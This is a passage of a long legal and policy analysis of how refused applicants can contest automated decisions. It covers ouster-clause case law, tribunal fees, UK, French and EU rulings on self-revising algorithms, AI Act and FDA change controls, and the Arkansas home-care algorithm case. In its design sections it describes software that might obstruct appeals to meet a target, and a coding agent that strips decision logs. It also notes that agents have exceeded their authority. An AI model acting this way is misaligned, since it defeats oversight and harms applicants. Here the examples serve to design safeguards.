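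Lord Carnwath, who gave the lead judgment, applied the reasoning of *Anisminic* to the new words. A decision about jurisdiction, like any other, had to be legally valid for the clause to protect it. He thought the extra words still had some effect, because some questions of jurisdiction depend on facts. He added that a more explicit formula, covering any "purported" determination, might have excluded review.

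Lord Sumption dissented, arguing that the tribunal did the same job as the High Court and that any mistake it made about warrants lay within the power of interpretation that Parliament had given it. Ong (2020), in *The ouster of Parliamentary sovereignty?*, sides with the majority, reasoning that a tribunal can apply the law without having final authority over what the law is. Ong also points out that the tribunal's members serve five-year terms and that no rule prevents the government from cutting their pay, whereas High Court judges keep their posts until retirement and have protected salaries.

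Narrow reading has an obvious weakness. Each judgment shows the next drafter which words to add, and in 2022 Parliament added them.

### A constitutional minimum

Where a written constitution protects the courts, even a carefully drafted law may not be able to prevent review. Quebec created a Professions Tribunal to hear appeals from disciplinary committees, declared its decisions final and barred the ordinary court remedies against it. In *Crevier v Attorney General of Quebec* (1981), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a province could not do this. Section 96 of Canada's constitution gives the federal government the power to appoint the judges of each province's superior courts. Chief Justice Bora Laskin reasoned that a provincial tribunal that could decide the limits of its own jurisdiction without review would in effect be a superior court, and the province had no authority to appoint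 the members of such a court.

The protection is limited. Laskin accepted that a province could shield its tribunals from review of legal errors that did not affect their jurisdiction. The ruling also rests on a clause about who appoints judges, which does not mention a right to challenge decisions.

The Australian case concerned an asylum seeker known in court papers as S157. The Refugee Review Tribunal had refused the applicant a protection visa, and the applicant said the tribunal had relied on damaging material without giving them a chance to respond. The Migration Act declared such decisions final, barred judges from making certain orders against them, and set a 35-day limit for applying to the High Court, the country's highest court.

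In *Plaintiff S157/2002 v Commonwealth* (2003), the High Court upheld the clause but read it so narrowly that it had little effect. The clause covered decisions made "under this Act", and the judges held that a decision exceeding the tribunal's powers was not made under the Act. This reasoning resembles *Anisminic*, but section 75(v) of the Australian constitution also gives the High Court jurisdiction whenever someone seeks certain orders against an officer of the federal government. Five of the judges described this as an entrenched minimum of judicial review, which Parliament could not remove by extending the clause to "purported" decisions. Parliament later rewrote the time limit for seeking review to cover purported decisions, and in 2007 the High Court struck that limit down because it made no allowance for people who had good reason to be late.

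Section 75(v) protects people only against federal officials who exceed their powers. It does not cover errors officials make within those powers, or help an Australian bank's customers challenge the bank's decisions.

India's government went further by writing the exclusion into the constitution. The 42nd Amendment of 1976 allowed legislatures to create tribunals for certain disputes, such as those over public employment, and to bar every court except the Supreme Court from hearing them. Parliament used this power in 1985. Because the constitution now authorized the exclusion, judges could hardly say that it conflicted with the text.

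Seven judges of the Supreme Court of India nevertheless struck it down in *L. Chandra Kumar v Union of India* (1997). They relied on the basic structure doctrine, which the court had announced in 1973. Under this doctrine, Parliament may amend the constitution but may not destroy its essential features. The judges held that review by the High Courts and the Supreme Court was one of those features, so even a constitutional amendment could not remove it. The court thus enforced the kind of implied limit that da Silva defends for Brazil.

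The tribunals remained, and people still had to take their disputes there first, but they could then ask two judges of a High Court to review the result. The amendment had left open a discretionary appeal to the Supreme Court, which the judges deciding the case found too expensive and too hard to reach to be a real remedy for most people.

### Fees that kept people away

Fees can put a court out of reach even when everyone has the right to use it. Employment tribunals in Great Britain hear claims about unpaid wages, unfair dismissal and discrimination. They charged nothing until July 2013, when the Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for the courts, introduced fees by order. A single claimant had to pay £390 for a simpler claim and £1,200 for a more complex one, such as unfair dismissal. An appeal cost another £1,600. The order did not change any employment rights or deadlines.

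In *R (on the application of UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017), a case brought by a trade union over tribunal fees, Lord Reed of the UK Supreme Court found that the number of claims tribunals accepted had fallen by 66–70% over the long term. The simpler, cheaper claims fell most. The government had assumed that, at worst, claims would fall by 5% for every £100 of fee, or roughly a fifth for a claim with a £390 fee, before any fee waivers. The Ministry of Justice estimated in a review that an improving economy would have reduced single claims by only about 8%, and it attributed the sharp fall to the fees.

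The Lord Chancellor replied that nobody had proved the fees made it impossible to claim, since people might have chosen to spend their money on something else. The Court of Appeal had accepted this argument and wanted evidence of what typical individuals could afford. UNISON supplied hypothetical households. In one, two parents on the minimum wage had two children and an income £231 a month below what researchers considered an acceptable standard of living. A complex claim would have cost them £770 after the fee reduction. The Lord Chancellor calculated that they could save enough in about a month if they stopped spending on things like clothing and social life. Reed pointed out that children who outgrow their clothes eventually need new ones, so the family would only be delaying much of this spending.

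The waivers did little to help. A claimant whose household had £3,000 in savings got no reduction in any tribunal fee, however low its income. The Lord Chancellor could also waive fees in exceptional circumstances, but officials did so only 31 times in a year when people brought 86,130 claims. Even for someone who could afford the fee, a small claim might not be worth bringing. A quarter of those who won claims for unpaid wages in 2013 received less than £500, and many successful claimants had trouble collecting anything.

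The judges unanimously quashed the order. According to Employment Cases Update's *R (on the application of UNISON) v Lord Chancellor [2017] UKSC 51* (2017), the fall in claims was so sharp, substantial and sustained that the court inferred a significant number of people must have found the fees unaffordable, even without conclusive evidence about individuals. This reasoning matters beyond employment law because people who give up on a claim rarely leave evidence of why. The government had hoped the fees would filter out bad claims, but the share of claims that succeeded went down after it introduced them.

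The legal argument was about how much power the Tribunals, Courts and Enforcement Act 2007 had given the Lord Chancellor. The Act let him set fees, but it did not expressly let him set fees that kept people from bringing claims. Reed drew on older cases about prisoners to show that a minister needs clear authority from Parliament to hinder access to the courts in any way, and that even then the hindrance must go no further than its purpose reasonably requires. In one of those cases, prison rules required a governor to hold back a prisoner's application to court until the prison had investigated his complaint. The House of Lords held the rules unlawful, even though they would only have delayed his application.

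Parliament's approval did not make the fees lawful either. Both Houses had debated the draft order and voted for it, but the Act it was made under did not authorise what the order did. In *Employment Tribunal Fees and the Rule of Law*, Ford thinks the judgment has major implications for any system that leaves individuals to enforce their own social rights. Housing benefit is such a system, because the agency learns of a wrong refusal mainly when someone appeals.

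### An exclusion that worked

The Tribunals, Courts and Enforcement Act 2007 now contains an ouster clause that the courts have accepted. Someone who loses in the First-tier Tribunal, which hears many disputes with British public bodies, can ask the Upper Tribunal for permission to appeal. Under section 11A, in force since July 2022, if the Upper Tribunal refuses, its decision is final and no other court may set it aside.

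The section's drafters had evidently studied the earlier cases. It defines "decision" to include "any purported decision", the wording missing in 2019. It also provides that the Upper Tribunal does not exceed its powers by making an error, which rules out the reasoning Reid used in 1968, and it excludes judicial review by name.

An Albanian known in court as LA tested the section after the Upper Tribunal refused permission to appeal. In July 2024, three UK Supreme Court judges held in their *Permission to Appeal decision* that they had no jurisdiction. They called it "hopeless" to argue either that the section was ineffective or that Parliament lacked the power to enact it.

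Part of the reason was the clear wording, and part was that section 11A excludes most challenges but keeps some. A court can still ask whether the Upper Tribunal had a valid application before it, whether the right members sat, whether they acted in bad faith, and whether the procedure was so defective that it fundamentally breached natural justice. LA relied on the last exception and failed on the facts. The UK Supreme Court distinguished the section from the total exclusion that Carnwath had discussed in 2019.

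The decision also becomes final only after an independent tribunal has heard the case and a second has considered whether the first may have made a mistake. The review that Parliament removed was already narrow. In *Cart* (2011), the Supreme Court had limited review of the second tribunal's refusals of permission to appeal to cases that raised an important point or had some other compelling reason to be heard. An ordinary legal error that both tribunals miss will now stand, and somebody will lose a home or a visa because of it. But few systems allow every case to be examined a fourth or fifth time, and doing so takes judges' time away from other people's first appeals.

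We can't conclude much more from LA's case, because the judges refused permission in a few paragraphs and never had to consider a clause without exceptions. But Reed wrote the judgment on tribunal fees, joined Sumption's dissent in 2019 and sat on the panel in 2024. His record suggests that, in his view, Parliament may close a route to the courts in clear words, but a minister may not do so under a general power.

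### What ministers may change in the UK's safeguards

Ministers do have specific powers over the four safeguards that Article 22C of the UK GDPR requires for automated decisions, including the right to contest the result. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 set these powers out in Article 22D, and the whole scheme has been in force since 5 February 2026. There are three powers, which ministers exercise by regulation:

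| Paragraph | What ministers may do | Can they reduce protection? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22D(1) | Declare that a described kind of case does, or does not, have meaningful human involvement | Yes, because Article 22C does not cover decisions with such involvement |
| 22D(2) | Declare that a type of decision does, or does not, have an effect as significant as a legal one | Yes, except where the decision has a legal effect |
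| 22D(3) | Require further safeguards, specify how and when operators must provide the existing ones, or rule out measures as inadequate | No. Article 22D(4) forbids them to amend Article 22C in this way |

Article 22D lets ministers add to the four safeguards but not remove any of them. For example, they could require operators to answer a challenge within two weeks, but they could not abolish the right to contest.

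But a minister can use regulations to exclude people from these minimum safeguards by narrowing what counts as an automated decision, as SCHUFA tried to do. Suppose officials at the housing agency spend 20 seconds on each refusal before signing it. At present, a refused applicant could argue that this is not meaningful involvement and that Article 22C therefore applies. Regulations under the first paragraph could declare that involvement is meaningful whenever an official has the case file open. All four safeguards would remain in the text, but none of the agency's 24,000 refused applicants would have them, although they could still use the ordinary appeal.

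Paragraph 2 is less of a risk to these applicants, because refusing a statutory benefit has a legal effect and ministers cannot declare otherwise. A job applicant whom software rejects at the first stage is more at risk, because the rejection probably does not change her legal position. Her protection then depends on whether the rejection has a similarly significant effect, and ministers can decide that it does not.

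When the Act was a bill, Lord Holmes, a member of the House of Lords, called the clause containing these powers one of the bill's more controversial elements. Both Houses must approve regulations, but they also had to approve the tribunal fees. Members can reject a draft but normally cannot amend it.

It is uncertain whether a court would stop a bad regulation. The reasoning in the UNISON case would help, since judges could ask whether Parliament clearly meant to let a minister describe a 20-second glance as meaningful. But that reasoning fits this situation imperfectly. UNISON concerned the right of access to an independent tribunal, whereas Article 22C gives people a right to challenge a decision before the operator itself. Reed also relied on a rule that ministers cannot use powers under one Act to cut down rights given by another, and here the rights and the power to narrow them are in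 the same chapter of one law.

Parliament could have avoided the problem by letting ministers widen the two definitions but not narrow them. Instead, it protected the list of safeguards and left the definitions they depend on much easier to change. The power is even more explicit for police and other law-enforcement bodies, because a parallel section lets regulations amend the text of the definitions.

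### Whether judges should override a clear statute

In 2019, Carnwath held that Parliament had not excluded the courts completely, so he did not have to decide whether it ever could. He discussed the question anyway and saw a strong case for refusing to give effect to any clause that wholly excluded review of a tribunal. He said that the courts, not the legislature, must ultimately determine the limits on such clauses. He thought some restrictions could easily be acceptable, such as a six-week deadline for planning challenges.

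Ong agreed with Lord Carnwath about the clause but considers these remarks revolutionary. Ong argues that if judges can deny effect to a validly enacted statute, Parliament is not sovereign. Voters can remove politicians who pass an ouster clause they dislike, but they cannot remove judges who refuse to apply it. Ong adds that judges are hardly neutral about the extent of their own power, so the maxim that nobody may be judge in their own cause counts against them too. Lord Wilson, another of the dissenters, complained that Carnwath offered no firm test for predicting which clauses the courts would accept.

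The rule-of-law reply is that courts help a democracy get its laws obeyed. In his judgment on tribunal fees, Lord Reed wrote that without access to the courts, laws may become a dead letter and the election of the people who make them a "meaningless charade". Lord Lloyd-Jones, in the majority in 2019, thought that parliamentary sovereignty required an independent body with authority to interpret Parliament's legislation. In *Anisminic*, rules made under an Act of Parliament specified who could claim, but if no court could intervene, the commission could have applied different ones.

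This reply works well against an official who ignores the legislature's rules, but less well when the legislature has deliberately chosen a different independent body to interpret them. The two sides also agreed on more than their rhetoric suggests. Even Sumption accepted that Parliament cannot sensibly intend a tribunal to have legal limits and also intend that no court should be able to enforce them. He disagreed with the majority about whether a specialist tribunal of senior lawyers could settle questions of law within its own field. Section 11A allows this to a limited extent, for a tribunal whose judges are independent and whose gravest failures a court can still correct.

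The democratic objection seems weaker against a clause that removes every independent review. That objection relies on voters to repair a bad law, but without reversals on appeal they may never learn that the law is bad. Refused benefit applicants are also a small and mostly poor group, so a government might lose very few votes by taking away their appeals. These seem good reasons for judges to resist such a clause, but whether British judges would do so is an open question.

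The source of judges' authority to resist matters. Australia's High Court can rely on section 75(v) of the constitution, which voters can amend by referendum, so the charge that it has overruled the people is weak. India's judges relied on a doctrine that the constitution does not spell out, and Parliament cannot reverse their ruling by amendment. That is a concern even for those who admire the result in *Chandra Kumar*, because judges who identify one essential feature can later identify others.

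### What carries over to an agency or a company

The democratic objection gives an operator almost no protection. The director of the housing agency is unelected, and her memo on appeals is not an Act of Parliament. Her legal position is much closer to that of the Lord Chancellor when he made his fees order, and a court that overrules her is usually enforcing the legislature's will. Under UK law, she would need clear statutory authority to charge a fee or impose an internal review that kept people from the tribunal.

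The judges' inference from the fall in claims applies here too. If the director introduced a £60 fee and appeals fell from 1,440 a year to 720, she could not settle the matter by saying that no individual had proved hardship. She would have to offer another explanation that could account for a drop of that size. The Ministry of Justice tried to do this by pointing to the economy, but failed.

Section 11A is a fair model for an agency that wants some disputes to end. The agency could propose that a refusal become final once an independent tribunal has heard the appeal and a second judge has found no arguable error, with exceptions for bad faith and serious unfairness. Because this would make it harder for some people to challenge a refusal, it is one of the changes that need outside consent. Section 11A would not justify making the agency's own internal review final, because it ends review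 only after independent judges have considered the case.

Much less of this case law applies to private lenders. The constitutional provisions in Canada, Australia and India limit governments, and judicial review in the UK is mainly a remedy against public bodies. A lender's customers depend on their contract, consumer law and statutory rights such as those in Article 22C. English courts have long refused to enforce contract terms that exclude them entirely, but they do enforce arbitration agreements, and arbitration can be expensive for someone disputing a small loan. A designer who wants the equivalent of *Anisminic* for a private operator has to write it into the terms and give an outside body the power to enforce them.

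Courts also need something to review. In each of these cases, the government had left a statute, an amendment or an order that a judge could interpret or quash. When the agency's database administrator shortens a retention setting, there may be no such text, and the first person to notice may be an applicant who asks for her file after it has been deleted.

Even a successful case takes years. The commission rejected Anisminic's claim in May 1963, and the House of Lords ruled in December 1968. The tribunal fees lasted four years, while people usually have three months to bring a tribunal claim. Quashing the fees order could entitle those who had paid to a refund, but most of those the fees had deterred were by then far past the deadline.

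## Deciding which rules the software may revise by itself

A minister who changes a rule issues an order that a judge can quash, but self-revising software can change the rule for refusing benefits overnight without anyone signing anything. France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, held in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) that a public authority cannot base a decision about an individual solely on an algorithm that can revise the rules it applies without the operator's control and validation.

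### Why the operator has to control the rules

The bill before the court let French public bodies decide more individual cases by algorithm alone. A group of senators objected that authorities would then stop considering each person's situation. They were most worried about self-learning algorithms. If software rewrites its own rules, they argued, officials can't know which rules produced a decision, and nobody can publish the rules beforehand. They also argued that the authority would be giving the software its power to make regulations.

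The court answered that the bill only let an authority assess people by rules and criteria that the operator had defined in advance. The algorithm could apply existing law but could not make new law, so nobody had given away the power to regulate. The court also relied on three conditions:

- The decision must state that it rests on an algorithm, and the authority must explain the algorithm's main characteristics to the person on request. If it can't do so without revealing a protected secret, it can't decide by that algorithm alone.
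- The person must be able to appeal to the administration, which may not decide the appeal on the algorithm alone. If the case goes to court, the judge may demand the algorithm's characteristics.
- The algorithm may not use sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or political opinions.

Under the condition on secrecy, a French authority that must keep an algorithm's workings secret cannot let the algorithm decide alone. SCHUFA, by contrast, withheld its factors and weights as trade secrets and continued to score people.

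The condition on appeals prevents an authority from answering an appeal by running the same software again. If the housing agency did that for the woman whose partner had moved out, the software would find the same wages on file and refuse her again. An official could still look at the software's result before deciding, so the protection depends largely on how independent that official is.

The bar on self-revision comes from a duty to explain. The operator must understand and control the algorithm and its changes well enough to tell the person affected, in detail and in plain terms, how it worked in their case. An operator that has not checked and approved the current rules can't do this. The court therefore upheld this part of the bill but read it as excluding software that revises its own rules without the operator's checking and approval.

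The ruling applies to public authorities, not to lenders. It also applies only where the algorithm is the sole basis of the decision, so a case may fall outside it if an official signs the decision. The court did not specify whether the operator must approve every revision or may approve a range of revisions beforehand. Its reason for the bar is compatible with approving a range, provided the operator can still explain which rule applied to each person. But its statement that the operator defines the rules and criteria in advance suggests a stricter requirement.

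### Opacity and the right to a remedy

Four years later the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reached a similar result by different reasoning. The case concerned booking data that airlines pass to a special unit in each member state. The unit's software compares passengers with databases of wanted people and with "pre-determined criteria" for picking out possible terrorists and serious criminals. An official must then review every match individually. That review is clearly needed, since five out of six of the people identified in 2018 and 2019 were false matches, according to the CJEU judge Biltgen (2024) in *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in the Case Law*.

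In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the CJEU held that criteria are not "pre-determined", as the EU directive requires, if software can rewrite or reweight them without human intervention or review. The court also reasoned that it might be impossible to understand why such software had matched a particular passenger. This could make the official's review and the monitoring of lawfulness pointless. It could also deprive the passenger of the effective remedy that Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees, particularly if she wanted to show that the software had discriminated against her.

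The judges said that a passenger must be able to understand how the criteria and the programs work before she decides whether to go to court, although the authorities need not reveal the criteria themselves at that stage. Once she is in court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs work. The passenger must be able to examine them too, except where state security is under threat.

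Officials must still keep changing the criteria, but the software may not change them unsupervised. The directive requires the authorities to review the criteria regularly, and the judges added that the authorities must use experience to reduce the number of false matches.

The ruling's scope is less clear. It interprets a directive on air passengers and uses the term "machine learning" loosely, since many machine-learning models stop learning before anyone uses them. A commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023) describes the ban as covering systems that can change their criteria or weights without human intervention or review. The directive does not cover benefits agencies, but their applicants need to understand a refusal for much the same reasons.

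### Four arrangements compared

An agency can let its decision rules change in four ways, which differ in who has approved the rule that refused a particular person.

| Arrangement | How a decision rule changes | What a refused applicant can find out | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed model | Only when the agency replaces the model | Which model applied to her | Errors last until the next replacement |
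| Updates approved one by one | A person approves each version before use | Which version applied, and who approved it | Approval becomes routine if updates are frequent |
| Changes approved in advance within limits | The software makes the change, inside a range that people have set | The range and, if the agency recorded it, the value on the day | The range may be too wide |
| Continuous learning | The software adapts to new cases, with no set limit | Only what the agency happened to store | Nobody approved the rule that refused her |

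A fixed model is the easiest to challenge, but it isn't always best for applicants. Suppose a model built before a rise in the minimum wage treats a jump in income as a sign of an undeclared second job. It will keep refusing honest applicants until the agency replaces it.

Continuous learning fails the French test whenever the software decides alone. Approving each update separately fits both rulings well, but an agency may want small adjustments faster than its staff can approve them. Setting limits in advance is meant to allow faster changes while keeping the agency in control. Regulators have worked out the details of such limits mainly for products, and most fully for medical devices.

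### How advance approval works in the EU and the United States

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, must show that it meets the Act's requirements before anyone uses it. This is the conformity assessment. Article 3(23) defines which later changes count as a "substantial modification", and Article 43(4) sets out what happens if one does. For a change to software already in use, the steps are:

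1. Ask whether the provider foresaw or planned the change in the initial assessment. If so, the change is not substantial.
2. If not, ask whether it affects compliance with the high-risk requirements, such as those on data, transparency, human oversight and accuracy.
3. Ask also whether it alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.
4. If the answer to either of these last two questions is yes, the system needs a new conformity assessment. If the agency made the change, the agency takes over the provider's duties.

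Article 43(4) applies the first step to systems that continue to learn. Their changes are not substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128*, in the Act's preamble, is slightly stricter about other changes and calls for a new assessment whenever a change "may affect" compliance. That test is safer for operators, who often can't tell beforehand whether a change will affect compliance.

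The provider can strongly influence the answer to the first question. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper prepared with support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft, points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment. A provider that declared in advance that a threshold might move between 0.10 and 0.90 would rarely need a new assessment. For benefits software, the provider also carries out the assessment itself, with no outside body to object that the range is too wide. The paper does note that changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

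The Act's test also leaves out part of what people need to challenge a decision. The high-risk requirements include logging and human oversight but not an appeal, so moving the agency's appeal form behind a login would probably not count as a substantial modification. These requirements do not apply to benefits software until December 2027.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a similar idea for medical devices, but it examines the limits itself. Congress authorised "predetermined change control plans" in 2022, and the FDA finalised its guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024. Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumours in scans and expects to retrain it:

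1. The company describes the specific changes it plans, such as retraining the software to read images from a new make of scanner.
2. It writes a protocol for each change, covering the data, the retraining method, the tests that the new version must pass and the way it will release the update.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, both singly and together.
4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to sell the device.
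5. When the company makes a planned change and the new version passes the tests, it can release that version without a new application.
6. If the change falls outside the plan, or the new version fails, the company can't rely on the plan and may have to apply again.

The housing agency could copy this, with the tribunal or a regulator in the FDA's place. Testing would be harder, because a company can check its tumour software against biopsies, but the agency has nothing similar for the 22,560 refusals a year that nobody reviews. To know whether a new version was better, it would need officials to decide a random sample of cases afresh. It would also have to add protection for appeals, which a plan for keeping patients safe has no reason to include.

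### A threshold that the software may move

Suppose the agency has outside consent to use a score for the risk of overpayment. The score runs from 0 to 1, and the software refuses any application that scores at or above a threshold, currently 0.65. Once a month the software may reset the threshold to any value from 0.60 to 0.70. It may not change notices, logs or the routing of appeals.

How much power this gives the software depends on how many people score between the two limits. Suppose that of 10,000 applicants a month, 1,700 score 0.70 or more and 2,300 score 0.60 or more. The software can grant or refuse the applications of the 600 people in between by moving the threshold. The agency should therefore limit each move in people as well as in points, for example by barring any single move that adds more than 100 refusals a month.

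The range also works only if the model keeps calculating scores the same way. If the software could change the model's weights too, it might add 0.05 to everyone's score. With the threshold at 0.60, it would then refuse everyone who used to score 0.55 or more. This would have the same effect as lowering the threshold to 0.55, which is outside the range the agency approved. So the weights have to stay fixed until a person approves new ones.

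A range alone gives an applicant little to challenge, since 0.61 and 0.69 are equally permissible. It is better to approve a formula as well, such as one that calculates the threshold from the overpayments auditors found in the previous month's sample. A reviewer could then recalculate the threshold to check whether the software had set it correctly. A formula also comes closer to meeting the French requirement that the operator define the rules in advance.

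The software must not be able to change the appeal process, even if everyone involved means well, because obstructing appeals could help it meet its target without anyone having designed it to do so. Suppose its task is to refuse as many risky applications as it can while keeping successful appeals below 50 a month, and there are usually 48. If it could send appeals through an extra login page, and half of the applicants gave up, successful appeals would fall to 24. It could then lower the threshold for refusal and refuse more people while staying below 50.

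Ordinary permissions can enforce most of this. The account that runs the tuning program can write only one number, and a separate check rejects any value outside the range. The account cannot access the letter templates, the log store or the appeals queue. Each refusal letter and decision record includes the score and the threshold in force that day. An applicant refused at 0.66 can then dispute her score, show that the software misapplied the formula, or argue that the range is unreasonable.

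If the formula produces a value below 0.60 several months in a row, a person should investigate rather than rely only on the check to hold the threshold at 0.60. Conditions have probably changed beyond what the agency expected when it chose the range. Widening the range would make the standard less certain for applicants, so it is one of the changes that need outside consent.

### Fixed models can be opaque too

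A fixed neural network with millions of weights is no easier to interpret than one that changes every night. The concern about explanation in both rulings therefore applies to some fixed models as well. Under the French decision, an authority that couldn't explain a fixed model's results couldn't rely on that model alone either.

But people can at least test a model that stays the same. An expert helping the woman could rerun her case without her former partner's wages and see whether the refusal disappeared. The CJEU now expects operators to be able to give this kind of answer. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. As Biltgen recounts, the information she received about her credit rating suggested that it was particularly high. In 2025 the court held that the explanation must let a person in her position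 understand which of her data the process used and how far different data would have changed the result. A complex formula is not enough. The operator can give that explanation only if it still has the version of the model that refused her.

An operator could get much of the same benefit by storing every version of a model that learns continuously, so the objection is partly right and weakens the case for fixed rules. However, a rule that keeps changing makes it harder for one applicant to benefit from another's successful challenge. Suppose the tribunal reverses 40 refusals in March because the software misreads shared custody of children. If the rule has changed twice by April, the agency can reply that the fault belonged to an old version, and the next parent has to prove the fault again.

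### Approval can be a formality

Ljungholm (2026) warns that human involvement in automated decisions can amount to rubber-stamping what the algorithm has already decided. Approving updates can easily become a formality too. If the software retrains every night, an official has 365 versions a year to approve. She will probably get a summary showing that accuracy rose by 0.2 percentage points and approve the update on that basis.

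The French decision requires validation so that the operator can explain individual results, and an agency can test whether it is able to do so. Before a new version goes live, the agency runs last month's 10,000 applications through the old and new versions. It picks ten people whose results differ and asks the approving official to write the reasons each person would receive. If she can't, she hasn't validated the new version, even if she has signed off on it.

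Reviewing an update properly might take an official a day. She could do that four times a year but not every night, so an agency that wants real approval has to limit how often its software changes. If she instead approves a range in advance within which the software may revise its rules, there are fewer approvals and more time for each. But an official can approve a foolish range as carelessly as a foolish update, and nobody may look at the range again. If the approval expired after twelve months, someone would at least have to reconsider it.

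### Updates from suppliers and changes to prompts

Decision rules can also change without any action by the agency. In one of CERRE's examples, a supplier of recruitment software replaces its underlying general-purpose AI model with a newer version, which significantly affects the software's accuracy. Under the AI Act, whether this is a substantial modification depends partly on whether the initial assessment anticipated it. The French decision instead requires the operator to have command of the algorithm and its changes, which an agency can hardly have if it doesn't know its software has changed. If the software decides alone, an update the agency doesn't know about would therefore seem to breach French law, even if the supplier had planned for it.

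The contract should let the agency decide when an update takes effect. The agency can also run 500 old cases through the software each night and stop issuing refusals if the results change without a scheduled update. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the agency would have to measure the normal variation first. Suppliers withdraw old versions of the models they host, so an agency can often delay an update but not refuse it permanently.

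Even an announced update can cause problems in other systems that rely on the updated one. CERRE describes a hospital where one tool estimates the risk of surgery and another uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of its ward alarms. An update to the first tool makes it more accurate for elderly patients and stays within its change control plan, but the alarms may get worse even though nobody has changed them. The housing agency would have the same problem if it bought income estimates from a supplier. A new way of estimating self-employed people's earnings could push hundreds of them over the threshold, even if the threshold stayed at 0.65.

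If the agency's software is built on a language model, some of its decision rules may be in the prompt, the written instructions that the model receives with each case. CERRE lists revised prompts among the changes that can alter a system's risks. Suppose someone adds the sentence "Treat a partner as resident unless the applicant proves otherwise." The woman whose partner has left would then have to prove that he is gone. The added sentence is a decision rule, even though it looks like an office instruction, so it needs the same approval as a change to the threshold. The inventory should also list everyone who can edit the prompt.

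### AI agents that write the operator's code

An AI agent is software that uses other programs to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Operators can use agents to write and maintain their code. Limits on the decision software don't apply to these agents, because each agent is a separate program with its own access.

Suppose a developer at the housing agency asks an agent to reduce storage costs. Decision logs take up most of the space, so the agent rewrites the logging function to keep only the outcome of each case. The new code does what the developer wanted and passes the usual tests, but from then on a reviewer has almost nothing to examine. The agent would have stayed within its instructions, unlike some AI agents that have exceeded the authority their operators gave them.

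The AI Act does not settle who would be responsible if an agent took on high-risk work without being assigned it. Under one of the Act's main rules, a company is responsible when it gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose. CERRE observes that this rule assumes somebody chose the purpose. The rule fits poorly when an agent connected to an organisation's systems takes on such work through its own behaviour.

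The agency can let an agent write code freely while restricting what goes live. The agent works on a copy and proposes changes. Any change that affects logging, notices, deadlines or the routing of appeals needs approval from a named person outside the development team, and the agent has no password that would let it release the code. A second agent can help find mistakes, but its approval does not count as validation by the operator.

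The list of protected files has to include itself. Otherwise an agent could take the logging code off the list in one change and rewrite that code in the next.

Protecting a list of files doesn't prevent every change to the appeals process. The appeals code may rely on a shared function for adding days to a date, which nobody thought to put on the list. An agent that tidied up this function could shorten every applicant's deadline by a day. The release check should therefore test results as well as files, for example by confirming that a refusal dated 1 March still produces a letter with a deadline of 31 March.

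## Announcing rule changes early enough for people to oppose them

An agency can approve a change carefully and still put it into effect before anyone outside the agency has time to object. The US Administrative Procedure Act addresses this by requiring federal agencies to announce most new regulations before adopting them. Many states have similar laws.

### When an algorithm is a rule

In *Contestability*, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin outlines the notice-and-comment process. An agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments for at least 30 days, reads all of them, perhaps holds hearings, and then adopts a final rule. It must consider the comments but doesn't have to follow them. A court can set aside a rule if the agency skipped the process.

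The federal statute does not require agencies to use notice and comment for rules about their own procedure, which can include appeal rules, or for matters relating to public benefits. Unless another law applied, a federal housing agency might not have to announce a new way of deciding claims or hearing appeals.

Software can also fall outside the process if the agency treats it as office equipment. According to Bellovin, some courts have held that installing a new computer system amounts to changing a regulation. This makes sense when the software replaces individual judgement, because the agency is then deciding how to treat everyone who applies from then on, rather than settling one claim. If the software only calculates an already published formula faster, the agency has made no new rule.

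After a workshop with officials, companies and advocates, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) recommended in *Challenging the Machine* that government give public notice before it decides to automate. They argue that people can then challenge the whole system before it treats large numbers of them unfairly.

### Home care in Arkansas

Arkansas's ARChoices programme pays carers to help elderly and disabled people on low incomes to wash, dress and eat at home. The Arkansas Supreme Court's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017) describes a change in how the state decided each person's hours of care. For about seventeen years, nurses at the Department of Human Services had set the hours using their professional judgement. From January 2016, an algorithm used the answers to a 286-question assessment to put each person in one of 23 tiers. The department set the weekly hours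 for each tier, from 6 to 81, and nurses could not move anyone to another tier, even if they thought the result was wrong.

Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy and needs help with every daily activity, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32. Louella Jones, who has cerebral palsy and multiple sclerosis, went from 40 to 19. She testified that she had gone without food because she couldn't prepare it, and that she had been left in soiled clothes. The claimants' own figures, based on department data up to May 2016, showed that 47% of recipients had lost hours under the algorithm and 43% had gained them.

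The department had published the new rule in August 2015 in a 242-page packet. In the notice announcing it, officials described a merger of two older programmes and a higher hourly rate for personal care, but didn't mention the algorithm. In December the department wrote to tell recipients that the programme was getting a new name and that "You will continue to receive the same services". Officials also left out the algorithm when they asked a legislative committee to approve the rule.

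Seven recipients sued on 26 January 2017 and asked for an urgent order five days later. On 7 February, Judge Wendell Griffen temporarily barred the department from reassessing them or reducing their hours. The department appealed, arguing that it had substantially complied with the law and that the recipients had known about the rule. Arkansas requires at least 30 days' notice of the substance of a new rule, or of the subjects and issues involved. The state's Supreme Court thought the recipients would probably win on the question of notice and upheld the order. It also excused them from using the department's internal appeals first, because they would have suffered irreparable harm in the meantime and the appeals would have been futile.

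On 14 May 2018, Griffen barred the department from using the algorithm at all until it had "properly promulgated" the rule. Three days later, the department took an emergency rule containing the same algorithm to a panel of legislators, who approved it. State law lets an agency skip notice and comment if it finds an "imminent peril" to public health, safety or welfare, or if it must act quickly to comply with federal law.

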